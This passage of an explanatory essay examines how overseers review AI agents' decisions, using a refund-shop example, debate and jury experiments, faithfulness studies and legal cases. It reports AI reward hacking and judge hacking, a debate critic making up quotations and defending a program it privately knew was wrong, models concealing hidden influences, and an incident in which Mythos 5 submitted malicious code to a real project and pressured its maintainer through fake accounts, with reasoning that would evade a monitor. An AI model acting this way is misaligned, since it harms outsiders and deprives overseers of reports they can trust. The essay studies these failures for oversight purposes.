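| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
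| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debate added little and could lead them to abandon a right answer. In the earlier experiments with a hidden story, AI judges had no way to get the answer in advance, so debate could help them more.

Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected few of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges may have treated the false belief as an instruction to follow, so the result is weaker evidence of how models revise their own mistakes.

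### When the judge should decide without a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It studies a form of debate that resembles ordinary review. One AI system proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The same model plays both proposer and critic, and the critic is free to agree. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

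The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The judge's score, out of 100, gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of repeating what the debaters said.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
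|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

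Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. For the larger Qwen pair, wrong acceptances fell from 16.0% of all cases to 8.7%, while wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%. So the critic raised the repair rate without noticeably raising the corruption rate.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In one of the failed pairings, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, although it contained no such code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

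A stronger judge needs a critic less. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the judge's score under consultancy rose from 69 to 81, while its score with debate stayed at 83 to 84. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with simpler instructions the gain could have been due to chance. An overseer can use a small sample with known answers to test whether the judge needs the critic. If the critic labels the answers no more accurately than the judge does alone, the judge should decide without it.

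Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further speeches changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts in the three successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the score. For the Claude models, stopping after the first critique cut the estimated cost of checking a puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76.

Debate can also make an ambiguous rule more harmful. In earlier work by the same group on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests when they saw a debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks, and a later automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required a list one day shorter. The shop should therefore decide when its 30 days start before it asks two AI systems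 to argue about a late return.

### Training with one, two and three turns

Mistakes by the judge do more damage in training, because the AI system learns to repeat whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

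When the debate had one turn, the judge saw only the solution. The solver learned to win without being right, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

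With two turns, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one turn and 77.3% when the model trained on the right answers. Unlike with one turn, accuracy then stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak because, in work without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

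In a third turn, the solver could reply to the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge needed this reply. They weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words.

| Turns | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| One (solution) | Accuracy peaked, then fell | The solver learned to fool the judge even faster |
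| Two (solution and critique) | Accuracy stayed near its peak | Better than one turn, but much less reliable than with the standard judge |
| Three (solution, critique and reply) | No advantage over two turns | The best result, nearly as accurate as two turns with the standard judge |

The benefit of the third turn is compatible with the results of Elasky and colleagues, who used models that hadn't been trained against a judge. But in their weakest pairing, further speeches moved many verdicts towards acceptance without making the judge more accurate. An overseer with a weak judge could try adding a reply, but should keep it only if it improves verdicts on cases with known answers.

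### When debaters exploit the judge

A debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, a tactic researchers call judge hacking. Training encourages this because a trick that works gets the same reward as a good argument. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on length, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing more, since the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

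The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but this didn't keep it honest. It often confirmed them early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it earned its reward by getting solutions rejected. With the weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

People are also vulnerable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by putting a favourable claim early, using fallacies or jargon, or arguing at greater length. The researchers gave these techniques to the side accusing the real culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others.

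The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which techniques worked. Its debates came from only four stories, and the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none against the side using the technique. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate. However, a debater trained against human judges might find more effective techniques.

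### Whether a jury would help

A jury could make judge hacking harder if its members have different weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If five judges are each right 65% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 76% of the time. If the same trick fools all five, the vote is no better than one judge. Training against a jury rewards debaters for finding such tricks.

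The human votes in the study by Carro and colleagues give some support for using juries, but voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of its AI panels, and neither did increasing a panel from three judges to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, correct judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect ones (25.8% against 17.7% with three judges).

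Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

Combining the most accurate models into a jury doesn't guarantee much improvement over a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best three-member jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The top models shared most of their mistakes, like the correlated AI reviewers in earlier studies. An overseer should choose jurors that err on different test cases, even if some are slightly less accurate individually.

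The debaters in the jury experiments argued for assigned statements and hadn't trained to fool the jury, so the experiments don't show how well a jury would resist debaters that had learned its weaknesses.

### What to tell the judge

The judge's instructions can favour the agent's first answer or the critic's challenge. The overseer has to decide what knowledge the judge may use, who has to prove what, and what happens when the judge can't decide.

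If the judge may consider only what the debaters raise, any error the critic misses will stand, so the first answer gets more deference. If the judge may use anything it knows, it can overturn the answer for a reason neither side has had a chance to answer, and the review comes closer to deciding the question afresh. Kenton and colleagues let their judge rely on undergraduate mathematics but told it to reject solutions that cited advanced results without proving them. This guards against invented theorems but could also lead the judge to reject a correct answer because it cites a real theorem without proof. The shop could let the judge raise a fact of its own, such as a courier strike, as long as both debaters can respond before it rules.

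The burden of proof has a more direct effect. Elasky and colleagues told judges to reject a program only if they could trace a specific input to a wrong output, and to lean towards accepting when in doubt. This standard is close to clear-error review and, under the log-odds rule, suits an agent with a good record. If the agent instead has to prove every step, the critic can win by raising doubts, and the judge will overturn more correct answers.

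Demanding a specific failure can also lead a judge to invent one. In one case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that an earlier line of the program ruled out. Elasky and colleagues then removed the instructions on proof, doubt and independent checking. The Qwen judge's consultancy scores rose by about eight points and its debate scores hardly changed, but a gpt-oss judge did worse in both formats, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable. For programs, it would be safer to run the input that allegedly causes a failure before accepting the claim.

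The judge also needs to know whether it is reviewing the answer or the reasons for it. Kenton and colleagues asked only whether the final answer was right, so a judge that found a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem itself. The shop could instead review the reasons, as courts do with government agencies, and send a case back when the agent misreads the hospital letter, even if the refund is acceptable.

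When the judge is undecided, the default determines who wins. Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes and settles 70, 63 of them correctly. In the other 30, the agent is right 20 times and the critic 10 times. If the agent's answer stands in those cases, 83 of the 100 decisions are right. If the critic's answer stands, only 73 are right. If those cases go to a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, the total is 87. Letting the agent's answer stand makes sense only if the agent is usually right in the cases the judge finds hard, which overseers can check on a sample.

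Many experiments force the judge to pick a side. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, training that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, but in a live review, a draw can send the case to a person. The judge should also be able to reject both sides, because proving that a half refund for a coffee machine was wrong doesn't prove that the customer should get a full one.

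Debaters need a way to change their positions. In one transcript that Elasky and colleagues published, the critic endorsed a program and then worked out in its private reasoning that the program would fail on a certain input. It kept arguing that the program was correct because its instructions told it to keep defending its position. The judge rejected the program anyway, but an overseer would do better to let a critic withdraw its endorsement and report the error.

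## Checking whether an agent acted in good faith

The critic that kept defending a program after working out that it would fail was arguing in bad faith, and the judge could not tell this from its statements. Good-faith review has to catch agents like that, so an overseer who relies on it must be able to check that the agent was informed, had no conflicting aims, stayed within its authority and was honest about its reasons.

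Courts presume that company directors act in good faith, but an overseer has less reason to presume this of an AI agent, because the agent can be tested by rerunning it on an altered file for a few cents. The overseer should probably treat each condition for good faith as unmet until someone has tested it.

### Was the agent informed?

The shop can start with an access log that the agent can't edit. The agent's decision fails the good-faith check if it never opened the hospital letter, but a record that it did proves only that the text reached the model.

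The overseer can test whether the letter made a difference by changing it. Suppose the agent refuses the refund and claims to have weighed the customer's three weeks in hospital. The overseer changes the stay to two days, then to five weeks, and runs the agent 20 times on each version. If it refuses equally often with both, the letter probably played no part. The agent might sincerely believe that no illness excuses an 11-day delay, but then it should give that as its reason.

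During a long task, an agent that runs out of working memory usually writes a summary of its progress and continues from that, so an error in the summary can affect every later decision. The overseer should trace the facts behind a decision to the original records, not just to the agent's notes.

### Was it free of conflicting aims?

The companies that train and run an agent may profit from some of its answers, even though the agent itself has no financial stake. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe regular users of AI assistants four duties that the law imposes on trustees and advisers: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The argument is that developers control how an assistant behaves and design it in ways that invite people to rely on it, while users can't check whether it serves them. On this view, a developer that trains an assistant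 to increase engagement or keep subscribers has a conflict of interest, and must remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop.

Lange places these duties on companies, not on the AI system. If one company trains the agent and another runs it, each owes the duties that relate to what it controls. Legal scholars still dispute whether digital services owe users such duties, but an overseer can use the tests without settling that question.

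Lange also holds that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose randomly sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared prominently in search results. But when the researchers offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept it. An overseer who relied on complaints to find conflicts might never have noticed the sponsor's influence.

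According to *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents that earn commissions, the evidence operators usually collect doesn't establish whether an agent acted in good faith either. A disclosure banner doesn't stop the text below it from steering the traveller. Outsiders can't check an internal rule against promoting high-commission hotels, and the rule can fail unnoticed when the model changes. Sales tests show whether the traveller booked, but bookings can rise whether the agent recommends a better match or an overpriced hotel.

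A more direct test keeps the file the same and changes only the interest. A travel company could swap the commissions on two hotels and see whether the recommendation switches to the one that now pays more. The shop could run its 300 judgment calls twice, with and without a line in the instructions about this quarter's refund costs. These tests should use customers' real wording. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that one short request from the user removed the bias in all of them but gave no protection against harmful sponsored products. A tester whose questions happened to include such a request would wrongly clear the agent.

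Conflicts that come from training are harder to isolate, because the overseer can't swap the reward after training. Rewards can override instructions, as they did for the debate critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, so an overseer should ask the developer what the training rewarded. If training rewarded a refund agent for closing cases quickly, the shop should look closely at requests where the quickest answer is wrong.

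### Did it stay within its authority?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the law on people who act for others to AI agents. His main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should check in, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same gap, in which the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means and may choose ones the user never expected.

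American agency law gives human agents authority to do what they reasonably believe their principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. A sincere but far-fetched belief isn't enough. An overseer can apply the same test to an AI agent, so even a very deferential review doesn't have to take the agent's word about what it was allowed to do. Refunding a gift card exceeds the agent's authority whatever it believed. Paying a courier to collect the coffee machine might be within its authority if a sensible employee would have assumed the shop would approve.

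Software should enforce the limits that the shop can state precisely. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing decisions afterwards can't be sufficient, and that operators must restrict what an agent can do by technical means. Kolt similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and punishment will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If an agent recruits other agents, the logs and limits must cover them too. Otherwise the agent could use a helper to do something it isn't allowed to do itself.

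### Are its stated reasons the real ones?

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find the agent's motives there. Researchers test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced an answer by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as the user's opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

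In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these answers, depending on the model. When the hint was the user's opinion, they acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases. Young also describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

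The result also depends on which text the overseer reads. Young searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but in only 28.6% of the answers that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap and cites research on models that settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning for show. A keyword search can't distinguish admitting reliance on a hint from merely mentioning it, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but an overseer who sees only an agent's closing explanation clearly misses a lot.

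Hidden influences also appear when nobody plants a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. They prepared two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it significantly shifted the decisions and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

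Hidden influences shifted approval rates in all seven models by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate rose 3.7 points when an added sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

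A reviewer who read only one of those explanations would have found it sensible. They would have needed to see both to notice that the debts weren't the real reason. So a good-faith review that relies on stated reasons will pass decisions like this, however carefully the reviewer reads.

Stated reasons are still useful, but an overseer learns more from an admission of improper influence than from a clean explanation. Suppose an improper factor influences 10% of an agent's decisions and the agent admits it half the time. Every admission exposes a bad decision, but about 5% of the decisions with clean explanations were also influenced. If the agent admits it only 28.6% of the time, as in the visible answers, that share is about 7%. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that written reasoning can help monitors even when it is incomplete. But he also reports that models which had learned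 to exploit hints during training admitted it less than 2% of the time, so an overseer shouldn't count on admissions from an agent trained only on results.

Paired files give better evidence. The shop could take old requests, rewrite each customer's email to make the English more polished or less polished, and compare the agent's decisions on the two versions. It would need many pairs, because a four-point bias affects only 12 of 300 judgment calls. If the rewriting changes 7% of decisions in one direction and 3% in the other, the shop needs about 490 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. The shop would do most of this work only once for each version of the agent, since the result applies to every file that version handles.

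Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by planting biases in a model. The method found 34 of the 40 concealed biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model stated openly. But it can find only the influences that a person or model selects for testing, and rewriting one attribute may accidentally change others. Some of the influences may be legitimate, so a person has to decide which ones amount to bad faith.

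Another approach is to examine the model's internals. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how ideas emerge inside a model as it writes each word of its reasoning, then train a classifier to flag reasoning that doesn't match those ideas. A shop that rents its agent from another company usually doesn't have the access this requires.

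### An agent's answers about harm may not match its conduct

Some proposals for good faith rely on the agent's understanding of its duties. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) suggested writing legal standards such as fiduciary duty into an agent's instructions, so that it would follow their spirit in situations nobody had foreseen. The best model then available scored 78% on questions about such duties drawn from American court opinions, but an agent can recognise a duty and still not act on it.

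In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

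Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation. They took the model's summary of its own work and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model directly about the attack or let it resume its task. When asked, it usually answered that attacking would be out of bounds and would harm a real person once about four facts had been added. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with sixteen added facts, and in 3 of 25 when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

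Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm someone. The wording of the question affected the result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that no real person was involved, although many programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, without direct evidence, that training favoured conclusions that help a model finish its work.

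A standard that asks only whether the agent honestly believed it was acting properly has a problem, because a model might sincerely believe a conclusion it has talked itself into. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic repeatedly found biased reading of evidence and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An agent can show either fault without lying. To avoid excusing self-deception, an overseer should also ask whether the evidence would have convinced someone with no interest in finishing the task.

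The model's own notes were part of the problem, because the original summary described real people in terms that made them sound simulated. The researchers had to correct it before they began. An access log alone would have made the agent look well informed. Self-justifying reasoning can also mislead software that monitors agents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the other incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

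Good conduct can be equally hard to interpret. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Two newer Anthropic models almost never tried to deliver the code, but they also recognised much more often that they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models' values had improved.

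All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, most of them simulated, and much of it depends on what the models wrote about themselves. Even so, the refund shop has reason not to rely on asking its agent whether a refusal was fair. Since the models often gave the right answer when asked outside the task, the shop could ask a fresh copy of the agent whether a serious action is acceptable before it is taken, and block the action if the copy says no. Nobody has tested whether this would work, and it would fail whenever the copy lacked the relevant facts, as Mythos 5 did before the researchers added them.

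### Two bad refusals

Suppose the agent refuses the coffee-machine refund because the customer's email is in poor English, but writes that 41 days is well past the 30-day limit. When the overseer reruns the file with the email in polished English, the agent usually pays half and calls the delay short. The refusal looks reasonable and the request was in fact late, but the delay isn't why the agent refused.

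Suppose a different agent refuses the same request because of an honest mistake. The machine arrived on 28 April, and the hospital letter dates the stay "12/05 to 02/06", meaning 12 May to 2 June. The agent reads this as December 5 to February 6, concludes that the customer had left hospital long before the machine arrived, and explains this openly. It has read the file, stayed within its authority, and has no conflicting aim.

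| Standard of review | Refusal because of poor English | Refusal because of misread dates |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-decision | Overturned if the supervisor would pay, but the bias stays hidden | Overturned if the supervisor reads the dates correctly and would pay |
| Clear-error review | Probably stands | Overturned |
| Reasonableness review | Stands | Overturned if the overseer checks the reasons, but may stand if only the result counts |
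| Good-faith review that reads the stated reasons | Stands | Stands |
| Good-faith review that also uses paired files | Overturned | Stands |

The supervisor who redoes the first file may pay this customer without learning anything about the next one. A paired test exposes a problem that affects every customer who writes poor English, so the shop can correct the agent and reopen the earlier refusals. In the second file, the agent's motives were fine, so even a perfect test of motives would not help, and the shop needs a person or software to check the dates.

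### When good-faith review is enough

Good-faith review is easiest to justify where several answers are acceptable, because an overseer who changes one of them is mostly replacing the agent's preference with their own. This kind of review leaves sound decisions alone. It also takes little work, since software can check the access logs on every file and the shop runs most of its paired tests only when the agent changes.

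Good-faith review doesn't correct honest errors, and most errors may be honest. Even in the shop's invented figures, it left 90 of 100 errors in place. It will leave more if the overseer can't observe motives well, and the organisation may still feel reassured by having a review, as Green warned about human oversight in general.

One remedy is to test competence separately. When the law demands something open-ended, such as reasonable care, judges usually imagine themselves in the position of the person who decided, which they can't do with an AI. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that people who do the same work can give evidence about it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly compares self-driving cars with "careful and competent human drivers".

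An agent can meet every condition of good faith and still fall below that level, so the shop could require that level before the agent qualifies for good-faith review of its daily work. Experienced clerks and the agent would decide the same sample of files, and other clerks would judge the decisions without knowing who made them. The agent would pass only if it did at least as well as the experienced clerks. The shop would still need to watch for clear-cut errors, such as misread dates, because an agent with a good average can still make them.

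The organisation that runs the agent may not want to monitor it closely. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence of failures that a company then has to act on, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. If overseers presumed good faith, the company with the fewest records would find its agent's decisions easiest to defend. Overseers can remove that advantage by counting a missing log or an untested conflict against the agent.

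## Where the law limits deference to AI

The law requires a person to take part in some decisions, and an organisation can't limit itself to good-faith review of those decisions just because its agent has a good record. These rules rarely cover a shop deciding a $200 refund, but they often cover lenders, employers, health insurers and government agencies.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

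Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own side and to contest the result.

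According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 if an employee merely signs it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. Without the ruling, only the lender would have to explain the score, even though it didn't understand it.

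The same reasoning could cover an AI agent that only makes recommendations. If a loan officer refuses almost everyone the agent rates poorly, a court may treat the rating as the decision. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a lender should check which version is in force.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design each "high-risk" AI system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't specify how much overseers should defer to the system. An overseer who corrects only the system's clear errors could still comply, provided they can recognise those errors and have the power to correct them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces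 or other biometric data, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 22 already applies, so a lender can't wait until 2027 to arrange human review.

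### Spanish police and a 95% agreement rate

Regulators and auditors often look at how frequently people follow a system's advice. In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers answer a questionnaire and software called VioGén calculates her risk level for further violence, which determines how much protection the police give her. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. In 2022, the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases, and concluded that VioGén worked in practice as an automated system with little human oversight.

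The agreement rate alone can't establish that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software sets the risk too low in 100 of 1,000 cases and about right in the rest, and that officers raise 50 of the levels. If all 50 needed raising, errors fall from 100 to 50. If the officers choose the 50 at random, they correct about 5 errors and add about 45, so the total rises to about 140. Either way, they agree with the software 95% of the time. The ban on lowering a level also raises the agreement rate, because officers who think a level is too high have to leave it.

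Better evidence would come from test files with a deliberately wrong score, or from records of how long officers spend on a case and what they read. Later events are harder to interpret. If officers raise a woman's risk level and nobody attacks her, they may have overestimated the danger, or the protection may have worked.

A separate EU directive covers police work, so the SCHUFA ruling doesn't directly apply to VioGén. But a lender whose staff follow a score 95% of the time could have a legal problem even if they have good reasons to agree with it, because the SCHUFA test is how much the score determines the outcome, not whether the score is right.

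### Insurance denials

Several American rules require a clinician's judgment before a health insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool may assist, but it must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to public insurance for older Americans, require a professional with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds.

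These rules generally leave insurers free to approve care automatically. As with refunds, that makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong payment. For denials, the clinician has to form a view of the patient's case, so reviewing the AI's decision in good faith isn't enough.

Requiring a clinician to review a case doesn't ensure that the clinician reads it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the software sped up payment for routine tests. Still, an average review time of 1.2 seconds is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a high agreement rate, since nobody can assess a patient's history in that time.

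### The humanities grants case

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. They gave it a short description of each project and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether the project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The officials didn't define DEI or read the grant applications.

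ChatGPT linked DEI to a whaling museum, an edition of ancient Roman laws and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

Federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the grant cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered that the classifications were the government's own because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She found no evidence of meaningful review. The government couldn't name one grant that survived because an official had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

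Complete agreement is a worse sign here than it would be for VioGén, because many of ChatGPT's explanations made no sense. The endowment's acting chairman, who hadn't known that ChatGPT wrote them, rejected several when lawyers showed them to him. Before the cancellations, he had asked DOGE to spare projects whose listed explanation showed no connection to DEI, but the officials refused. His signature appeared on the termination letters, but he had no real power to overturn the decisions.

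More careful review would not have made the cancellations lawful. One official testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the film focused on a single race. Applying that criterion carefully would still have been discrimination. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how much review an agency must give an AI's output when the agency's criteria are lawful and it has the authority to decide. McMahon also didn't base the ruling on the ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, although the plaintiffs had raised that argument. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a trial court.

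The case shows that a court may want to see the prompts given to an AI and its answers. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller record, it produced about 3,700 more, and she relied heavily on the prompts and answers. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* advises companies to expect their own prompts and outputs to become evidence, and warns that superficial human review may give them little protection.

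### How strictly courts should review decisions made with AI

Legal writers disagree about whether courts should defer at all when a judge or agency has used AI. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the Louisiana appeals judge Schlegel sets out the case for having appeals courts decide the issues afresh. They already do this for questions of law, and he would consider extending it to findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages whenever AI played a part in them. An appeals court can examine a trial judge's reasoning, but it can't see how an AI system weighed the evidence or whether biased training data affected the result. The usual reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to observe the witnesses, may not apply either.

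This argument is strongest when the AI system effectively made the finding. If a judge listened to the witnesses and used AI only to organise the transcript, deciding the matter again from scratch would discard what the judge learned in the courtroom. It could also discourage judges from disclosing that they used AI. Schlegel concedes that his approach would add to appeals courts' workload and might slow cases down. He wants any new standard to be able to change if AI becomes easier to explain. He doesn't consider whether the second decision would be more accurate, and human overrides can add errors.

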